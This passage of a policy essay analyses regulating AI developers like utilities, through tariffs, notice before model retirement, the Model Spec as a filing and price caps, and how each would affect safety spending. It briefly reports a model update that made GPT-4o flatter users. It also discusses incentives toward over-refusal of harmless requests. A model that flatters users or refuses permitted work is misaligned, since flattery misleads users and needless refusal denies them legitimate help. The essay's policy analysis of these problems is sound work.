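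A tariff can also override promises made to a customer. In 1998, the US Supreme Court ruled against a telephone reseller that said AT&T had promised it better service than the filed tariff provided. The filed terms prevailed because the law forbade AT&T to give one customer a private advantage. If OpenAI had filed a tariff that allowed retirement on 15 days' notice, GPT-4o's users could not have enforced Altman's promise of "plenty of notice." They would have been better off with a tariff that specified 90 days.

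In 1996 the FCC decided that long-distance companies should stop filing tariffs for most domestic services. Competition had made the filings less useful for protecting customers. The advance notice also helped companies match each other's prices and delayed new offers. AI developers compete at least as actively as those companies did. If OpenAI had to announce every improvement four months ahead, Anthropic and Google could copy some of them before OpenAI's own customers got to use them.

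### Contracts that let developers change anything

Most users now have much less protection than a tariff would give them. Newman and Sawicki's *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time, and many of these also disclaim any duty to get users' meaningful consent. A substantial majority of the tools' terms exclude promises made outside the contract, so a chief executive's promise on X would probably be hard to enforce under them.

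Users who want to sue often face further obstacles. Newman and Sawicki found that 51% of the terms required arbitration and 47% ruled out class actions. These clauses are less common than in other online contracts. But most of the terms also tightly cap what a user can recover, so few people would spend months in arbitration over losing a $20-a-month chatbot.

The study is about contract terms, and a developer can usually change its model without changing those terms. A contract that promises access to ChatGPT, but not to a particular model or way of behaving, leaves OpenAI free to replace GPT-4o overnight. Even if a court struck down the clause letting OpenAI change its terms, GPT-4o's users would still have to identify a promise that OpenAI had broken.

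Newman and Sawicki recommend voiding some one-sided terms and penalizing companies that overuse them, because few users read notices or understand what they are agreeing to. They cite a study in which 0.2% of internet users clicked through to read the terms. Filing a behavioral specification with a regulator would therefore do little to inform ordinary users directly, but it would help journalists, researchers and business customers, who could warn other users.

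### The Model Spec as a tariff

OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec shows which rules a regulator could enforce. In describing its approach to the document, OpenAI wrote that two readers should be able to agree on whether an answer to a realistic request clearly follows or breaks the rules. A rule that meets this standard could go into a tariff.

The easiest terms to file are about what the company does. An inspector could check OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's objectivity by reading the system instructions. OpenAI has also said it does not intend to optimize answers for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit users. An inspector could check that promise against training records, but it might not have prevented the April 2025 update. Training on thumbs-up ratings made the model flatter users, and that is not the same as training for revenue or time.

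Some rules about the model's behavior are also specific enough that a regulator could test them by running thousands of cases and counting the failures. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use memories and earlier conversations. A preference the model has inferred must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher authority. The model must not claim to have deleted something unless it knows that it has. If a user once mentioned being pregnant, the model must not reveal it when drafting an email to her colleagues.

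OpenAI would have to file these rules as maximum error rates, because even a well-trained model sometimes breaks them. OpenAI has published a set of tests meant to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. The tests are a useful start, but a few examples can't distinguish a model that reveals a pregnancy once in 100 emails from one that does so once in 10,000.

Much of the revised Spec depends on judgment. A model should weigh the usefulness of something it remembers against the risk that the memory is out of date. Mowshowitz quotes a passage under which the model should neither follow instructions too literally nor privately decide what a person "really" wants. Suppose a user asks for an angry email to her boss. A model could write it, or write it and suggest waiting until morning, and both answers seem to comply. A regulator could choose to fault either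 one, which would give it considerable power over a product that millions of people talk to every day.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases. This would matter even more in a tariff, because a developer and a regulator would mostly argue about the hard cases.

The revision also retired most of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America. A model's style should now depend more on each user's preferences. This may well make the models more pleasant, but it means a tariff based on the Spec would hardly cover style, which many of GPT-4o's users cared about most.

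Enforcement could make the Spec vaguer. OpenAI writes it voluntarily and in some detail. If every precise sentence could lead to a fine, OpenAI's lawyers would have good reason to replace "must not reveal a pregnancy" with "should respect privacy," and a company that had published nothing would be safest. A law could reduce this problem by listing the subjects on which every large developer must file terms, such as grounds for refusal, the use of memories and the notice given before a model is retired. OpenAI could then keep the rest as guidance that it can revise at any time.

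### Four changes under these rules

The reversal of the flattering update shows how a notice requirement could delay an urgent fix. If OpenAI had needed to give 120 days' notice, the flattering version would have stayed in place from April 28 until August 26, 2025. A five-month suspension of the reversal could have extended this to late January 2026. Advance notice of the original update might have prevented it, but only if somebody had spotted the problem from OpenAI's description. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

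Both telephone rules allow for emergencies, and the FCC's 2026 order lets some emergency withdrawals of service become permanent, but the carrier still has to ask permission first. In an emergency, an AI developer should be able to act and report soon afterwards, as contractors can under the federal seven-day notice duty.

A gradual change of tone would probably escape both rules. Suppose OpenAI makes a model slightly less warm every month for a year. No single update breaks a filed term or clearly impairs the service, but a user who returns after a year finds the model's manner noticeably different. A regulator could have people compare each new version with the one from twelve months earlier in a blind test. If most of them could reliably tell the two apart by manner, the developer would have to announce the change. The developer shouldn't need permission, since a regulator has no good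 basis for deciding how warm a chatbot should be.

A **stricter refusal rule** fits a tariff much better. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) told the model to obey users and business customers except in specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. OpenAI could file the list of categories, and any addition would be obvious. If it barred the model from explaining how to make a certain class of painkillers, for example, chemists could object that they needed the information for their work.

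During a suspension, however, the model would have to keep giving explanations that OpenAI thought were dangerous. An American court might also regard the suspension as compelled speech. It would be safer to let the change take effect immediately and review it later, and the developer could exempt verified chemists in the meantime. The filing would also have to cover filters, which the Model Spec leaves out. Even then, OpenAI could keep the same list and train the model to interpret it more broadly, so the regulator would need to measure refusals as well as read the filing.

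A company can retire a model without changing its tariff. OpenAI's Model Spec applies to its models in general, so GPT-5.2 could follow every filed term that GPT-4o had followed and still disappoint GPT-4o's users. Only a rule like section 214 would cover that loss. It could require 90 days' notice, which OpenAI gave for o3, and an explanation of what the replacement does less well. Business customers could use that time to test the replacement, and individual users could save their conversations and try other models.

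### Reliance on a flawed model

Advance notice would have helped many GPT-4o users with little burden on OpenAI. Some needed time to finish a novel or change how they worked, and the abrupt removal may also have hurt some people who had come to depend on the model emotionally. OpenAI evidently could have kept the model running during a notice period, since it ran it for another six months after first removing it.

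But the same 90 days could have been dangerous for others. Suppose, hypothetically, that 900,000 people use a flawed model and it seriously harms one in 10,000 of them a year. During a 90-day notice period, it would harm about 22 more people, some of whom might die. If the replacement were just as likely to harm them, the delay would cause no additional harm. Nobody has published figures that show which case was closer to the truth for GPT-4o. Lawsuits are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish how often a model causes harm or whether its successor is safer.

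A developer could sometimes remove the danger without withdrawing the model. OpenAI tried this when it sent sensitive conversations to a newer model. Under section 214, GPT-4o's users could have argued that this impaired their service, and a strict regulator might have blocked the change until it held a hearing. Blocking it would have been a mistake, because people could still use GPT-4o for their novels while the newer model handled the conversations most likely to go wrong.

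Publishing a retired model's parameters would satisfy its most devoted users, because they could run it for as long as they liked. But the developer could never fix or withdraw those copies, so this option makes sense only for models whose flaws are minor.

A regulator should therefore be able to delay a retirement that is merely convenient for the developer, but not one for which the developer has specific evidence of serious harm. The developer should have to show the regulator that evidence within days. Otherwise, it could avoid a delay by calling any unprofitable model unsafe. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring GPT-4o, low use and better replacements, would have justified retiring the model but not doing so on 15 days' notice. If OpenAI also had evidence that the model was endangering people, 15 days was too long to keep it available to the users most at risk.

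## Price control and what it does to safety spending

Keeping an old model available for another 90 days costs money, and so do the filters, tests and human reviewers that make a model safer. Developers now decide how much to spend on these things and what to charge. Under rate regulation, the regulator's method for setting prices would partly determine whether customers or shareholders paid for extra safety work. How this would affect developers can only be inferred, mainly from electricity regulation.

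### Prices based on costs

Under cost-of-service regulation, the traditional American method, a regulator works out how much revenue a company needs and sets prices to bring in that amount. The formula is:

required revenue = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × asset base)

Operating costs include wages and fuel. The asset base is the money the company has invested in things like power lines but not yet recovered from its customers. Depreciation is the part of that investment it recovers each year, and the return pays its lenders and shareholders.

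Suppose a developer has $4 billion in yearly operating costs and $10 billion of assets. Its allowed return is 9% of those assets, or $900 million a year. If the assets last 40 years, as a power line might, depreciation is $250 million a year and the developer needs $5.15 billion in revenue in the first year. If they last two years, depreciation is $5 billion a year and it needs $9.9 billion.

Two years is a realistic life for a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good 21 months after releasing it. The regulator would have to guess each model's life in advance, and mistakes would be expensive. If a power line lasted 38 years instead of the expected 40, the error would hardly affect prices. But if the regulator spread the cost of a $10 billion model evenly over five years and the model was obsolete after two, there would be $6 billion left to recover. Either customers would pay for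 a model that nobody used, or shareholders would take the loss and demand a higher return next time.

The formula might also raise today's prices. Because the leading developers lose money, a regulator that let them recover all their costs would have to let them charge more. The regulator could instead exclude the cost of research it considered wasteful, but it would then have to judge which experiments were worth trying, which researchers often don't know.

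### A reason to buy more computers

In 1962 the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson argued that regulation of this kind encourages companies to invest too much. If investors would accept 7% and the regulator allows 9%, every extra $1 billion of assets earns shareholders $20 million more in the first year than they would have accepted. An extra $1 billion of wages earns them nothing, because customers only reimburse the expense. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* says utilities make their profit on capital investments and "not on tree trimming," though power lines touching overgrown trees helped start the 2003 blackout.

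A developer under this system would prefer buying chips to renting them from a cloud company. If the regulator counted training runs as assets, the developer could also profit from a larger training run that barely improved the model. In safety work, a second model that monitors the first would need computers, which would add to the asset base, while biologists who check answers about viruses would be an operating cost. The developer might therefore choose the monitoring model even where the biologists would catch more dangerous answers.

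### Price caps

A price cap loosens the link between a company's costs and its prices. In the version the economist Paul Joskow described in 2008, next year's price is this year's price multiplied by (1 + RPI − x), where RPI is inflation and x is the efficiency gain the regulator expects. With inflation of 3% and an x of 2%, a company can raise a $100 price to $101. If it cuts costs by more than the regulator expected, it keeps the extra savings until the next review.

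Letting companies keep some of what they save can greatly reduce costs. In the early 1990s, the company that balanced the power grid in England and Wales passed its balancing costs on to customers. Joskow reports that these costs rose from about $75 million a year to almost $400 million in three years. The regulator then introduced an incentive scheme, and by 1999–2000 the costs had fallen to about $25 million.

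But a regulator has to choose x, which is difficult even for power lines. Britain's first caps on local electricity networks were too generous, and Joskow notes that the original owners profited from the caps before selling to foreign buyers. *Incentives to Quality and Investment* (Cambini, Fumagalli and Rondi) reports that the Italian regulator's x for electricity distributors' operating costs ranged from 1.9% to 3.5% between 2004 and 2015.

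AI costs change much faster. If training costs halve every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated, they fall by about 65% in a year. Suppose a developer's answers cost $100 to produce and sell for $100, there is no inflation, and the regulator sets x at 40%. The price falls to $60. If the developer's costs fall by 65%, it makes $25 on the same answers. If they fall by only 20%, it loses $20. Reviews typically come every three to five years, so the developer might replace the model several times before the regulator corrects its mistake.

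Price caps weaken the incentive to overinvest, but service quality and infrastructure may suffer, according to Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Section II. Incentive regulation* (2013). American regulators seem to take this risk seriously. In a 2024 article, Joskow writes that they never use a price cap on its own for electricity distribution, but combine it with performance targets, profit sharing and regular reviews of the company's actual costs.

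### Who pays for $100 million of safety work

Ovaere (2017), in *Cost-efficiency and quality regulation of a public utility*, covers both systems with one formula. The regulator estimates what the company's costs should be and chooses a number b between 0 and 1:

allowed revenue = b × expected costs + (1 − b) × actual costs

When b is 0, this is cost-of-service regulation, and customers pay for any extra spending. When b is 1, the company's revenue is fixed in advance, and the company pays. Many real systems are in between. If our developer spends an extra $100 million on safety reviewers and the regulator hasn't included this in its estimate, the company and its customers split the bill as follows.

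| System | b | Developer pays | Customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure cost of service | 0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Australian electricity networks | 0.3 | $30 million | $70 million |
| Norwegian electricity networks | 0.6 | $60 million | $40 million |
| Pure cap | 1 | $100 million | $0 |

Under pure cost-of-service regulation, the developer has no financial reason to avoid safety spending that the regulator accepts as sensible, but it also has no financial reason to spend the money well. If it buys $100 million of monitoring computers that last two years, customers pay back the $100 million plus $13.5 million in returns, $3 million more than investors who wanted a 7% return would have needed.

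Under a pure cap, the $100 million comes out of profit, which falls from $900 million to $800 million, so the return on assets drops from 9% to 8%. A developer that instead cuts $100 million from its existing safety work raises its return to 10%. An unregulated developer also keeps what it saves, but it can charge more for a safer model if customers want one, which a developer already charging the maximum can't do.

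A price cap could also encourage developers to put off safety work until just before a price review. If the cap lasts five years and the new reviewers cost $100 million a year, a developer that hires them at the start pays $500 million before the regulator can include their cost in the next price, while one that waits until the final year pays $100 million.

A regulator can correct for this by paying the company for better quality. In Norway, the company bears 60% of extra costs. When reliability changes, it also gains or loses 60% of the estimated value of that change to customers. It therefore profits from any repair that costs less than the outages it prevents would have cost customers. Without the payment for quality, the repair would lose the company money.

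The payment can also be too large. Britain's electricity transmission companies paid roughly half of any extra cost but received the full estimated value of better reliability, so they could profit from repairs that cost up to about twice what they were worth. Ovaere's model predicts too much quality in such cases. A similar scheme for AI could easily increase over-refusal if the regulator paid a developer for giving fewer harmful answers but charged it nothing for refusing harmless requests.

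### Evidence from power cuts

Some American electricity companies moved from cost-of-service regulation to price caps or similar plans in the 1990s, and others did not. Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka (2010) used these differences to study how long and how often customers lost power from 1993 to 1999. *Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) summarizes their finding that quality got worse under plans without proper quality controls but improved under plans with quality standards backed by rewards or penalties.

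Cambini and colleagues note that the study also found that maintenance spending affected the length of outages. This suggests how a cap might do harm, since a company that cuts its repair crews saves money immediately but takes longer to restore power after the next storm. However, the companies were not assigned to the plans at random, and regulators may have added quality standards where they were already pushing companies to improve in other ways.

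Weiss and colleagues studied 143 electricity distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average length of outages per customer fell 40% and their frequency fell 45%. Some of this improvement might have happened anyway, but based on their statistical estimates, the researchers attribute a significant part of it to the incentives.

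Cambini and colleagues found a less simple pattern in the 115 zones of Italy's largest distributor from 2004 to 2009. Penalties led the company to invest more, especially in the zones with the worst service. Rewards had an effect only in the best zones, and neither made a difference in average ones. The incentives increased spending on equipment but had no detectable effect on operating spending. Italy capped operating costs but let the company pass equipment costs on to customers, so the company may have chosen the spending it could recover. A developer regulated the same way might respond to a fine for harmful answers by buying computers for a larger filter, even if it needed more people to review the filter's mistakes.

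The American result probably applies to AI in that a price cap with no quality standard is a bad idea. The damage could be greater than it was for electricity because it is harder to detect. Everyone notices a power cut, and companies record how long it lasts, but a user may never know that an answer was slightly worse, and a fraud victim may never learn that a model wrote the email. Competition would give some protection, since many AI customers can change models, while most households can't change the company that owns their power lines. But it would protect the qualities that customers can see, such as speed, better than it would protect strangers from a model's misuse.

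### Evidence from nuclear plants

The nuclear industry offers a test of what happens when price regulation ends. Around 2000, regulated utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies, which sold the power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed under price regulation. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally. Hausman measured safety by fires, serious enforcement actions, workers' exposure to radiation and unplanned power changes that indicated a malfunction. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales, but the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more power.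 Their operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, according to NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*.

The improvement in safety may not be real. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no clear sign that ending price regulation made the reactors less safe, though emergency shutdowns are so rare that a modest decline in safety would be hard to detect.

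Hausman suggests that the new owners took care because accidents reduced their sales. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so its owner loses a lot of profit every day it stands idle. Under cost-of-service regulation, a utility had less to lose from a shutdown. But this explanation depends on a strong safety regulator that can shut down a dangerous plant. Hausman also warns that the study could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, that owners don't bear the full cost of one because the law limits their liability, and that a plant about to close might skip repairs.

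Little of this applies to AI behavior. A developer loses sales when its servers fail, so it has a good reason to keep them running. It usually loses no sales when its model helps someone write a fraudulent email, and helping may even keep that person as a customer. No American agency inspects AI models as closely as the nuclear regulator inspects reactors. Export controls, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are not a substitute for routine inspection. The nuclear study is a reason not to assume that price regulation protects safety, but it gives little reason to expect developers to be careful without safety regulation.

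### What a developer could cut unseen

In late 2026, developers set their own prices. Individuals use a chatbot for free or pay for a subscription, often about $20 a month. Business customers usually pay for each token the model reads or writes, and large ones can negotiate discounts. Developers generally also charge for the tokens a model writes while it reasons, even though the customer may not see all of them.

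A regulator would have to decide what to cap. Under a limit of $10 per million tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would cost a cent. If the developer retrained its model to use 1,500 tokens for the same answer, the customer would pay 1.5 cents, and the developer would still be within the limit. A cap on the price of each completed task would avoid this, but someone would have to decide when two tasks were the same.

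A subscription creates the opposite problem, because the developer earns the same amount however little work the model does. If a user asks 1,000 questions a month and the developer's best model costs one cent per answer, answering them all with that model costs $10. Sending 600 of them to a small model that costs a fifth of a cent per answer reduces the total to $5.20. This saving would be sensible for the many questions where the user would notice no difference, but the small model might miss a dangerous combination when asked about mixing medicines.

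Developers sometimes switch models to protect users as well as to save money. OpenAI, for example, sent some emotionally sensitive conversations to a newer model for safety reasons. A ban on switching would block some useful precautions. A better rule would require developers to tell users which model answered.

A two-sentence refusal costs much less to produce than a long report, so a developer whose subscription price is capped would also save a little money each time its model refused. The developer probably wouldn't train a model to refuse for that reason alone, because annoyed users cancel their subscriptions. But it would have less reason to spend money fixing over-refusal.

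Monitoring may be the easiest thing to cut. Suppose a developer checks every conversation and finds 1,000 harmful answers a day. If it starts checking only one conversation in ten, it will spend less and find about 100, which will make its published safety record look ten times better. An electricity company can't hide outages by cutting inspections, because its customers notice when the power goes out.

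A regulator could send its own test requests from ordinary accounts, but it would need many. Fable 5's silent limits, for example, were expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, so a regulator sending 1,000 random requests would have had only about a one-in-four chance of encountering them. The regulator would do better to choose requests in the fields where it expected cuts and to inspect the developer's records of how much monitoring it did.

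The regulator could also leave safety costs out of the cap and let the developer pass them on to customers, as electricity regulators already do with some costs. The developer would lose nothing by hiring more reviewers, but it would be tempted to label ordinary expenses "safety," and the British balancing costs show the risk of passing everything on. Making the developer bear perhaps a fifth of the cost would discourage some waste without making safety work very unattractive.

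### Whether to control AI prices

The main argument for price control is affordable access. Vipra and Korinek worry that people and businesses without access to foundation models could be at a great economic disadvantage. A developer with a monopoly could charge more by selling less. They suggest that a cap on prices or revenue could help in that case, or that the regulator could approve or reject prices the company proposes.

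Price control could also protect safety spending from competition. Vipra and Korinek point out that developers racing each other may release models too quickly and invest too little in safety research. A company that could count on recovering its costs might face less of this pressure. This is a reasonable argument for cost-of-service regulation, but not for a price cap, which would add to the pressure. The argument also assumes that a company with secure revenue would be more careful, but the Averch–Johnson incentive might lead it to build a larger model instead.

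Vipra and Korinek themselves see serious difficulties with price control. Regulators may not know a developer's true costs, and innovation changes those costs quickly. If the allowed return is too high, the developer will overinvest. If politicians push prices too low, the developer may invest too little or reduce quality. Even a price cap requires regulators to examine the developer's assets, depreciation and return when they set or revise it.

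A regulator could try to avoid these problems by basing one company's revenue on what similar companies spend. Brown and Sappington (2023) explain in *Designing Incentive Regulation in the Electricity Sector* that this works only if the regulator allows for differences the companies can't control. With just a few leading developers, the comparison would be unreliable. If one developer spent $300 million more on safety than its rivals, a regulator looking only at total costs would also treat it as inefficient and could penalize it for being cautious.

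Brown and Sappington also argue that direct competition is often preferable where it isn't too expensive, because regulators find it hard to imitate. AI developers currently compete on price. OpenAI's price cut between o3 and GPT-5 was far larger than any electricity regulator would order. A cap set above the market price would only add paperwork, and one set below it could lead developers to make the hidden cuts described above. If some schools or clinics can't afford good models, a subsidy would help them without controlling the price for everyone else.

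Some academics support price control for AI models, but apparently no bill in Congress would impose it. Vipra and Korinek support it, and Narechania and Sitaraman include it among their possible remedies. Ramzanali and Rajan's neutrality draft would still let a developer raise prices tenfold for all its customers, and the reported terms of Jayapal's charter plan don't cover prices.

Vipra and Korinek's most useful idea for safety doesn't require price control. Regulators could require leading developers to invest in safety research in proportion to their risks, just as banks must hold capital in proportion to theirs. If the requirement were 5% of revenue, the developer with $9.9 billion in sales would have to spend $495 million. A minimum like this would stop a developer from increasing its profits by closing its safety team. But it would not ensure that the team did useful work, and auditors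 would have to decide whether to count work that made a model both safer and more capable.
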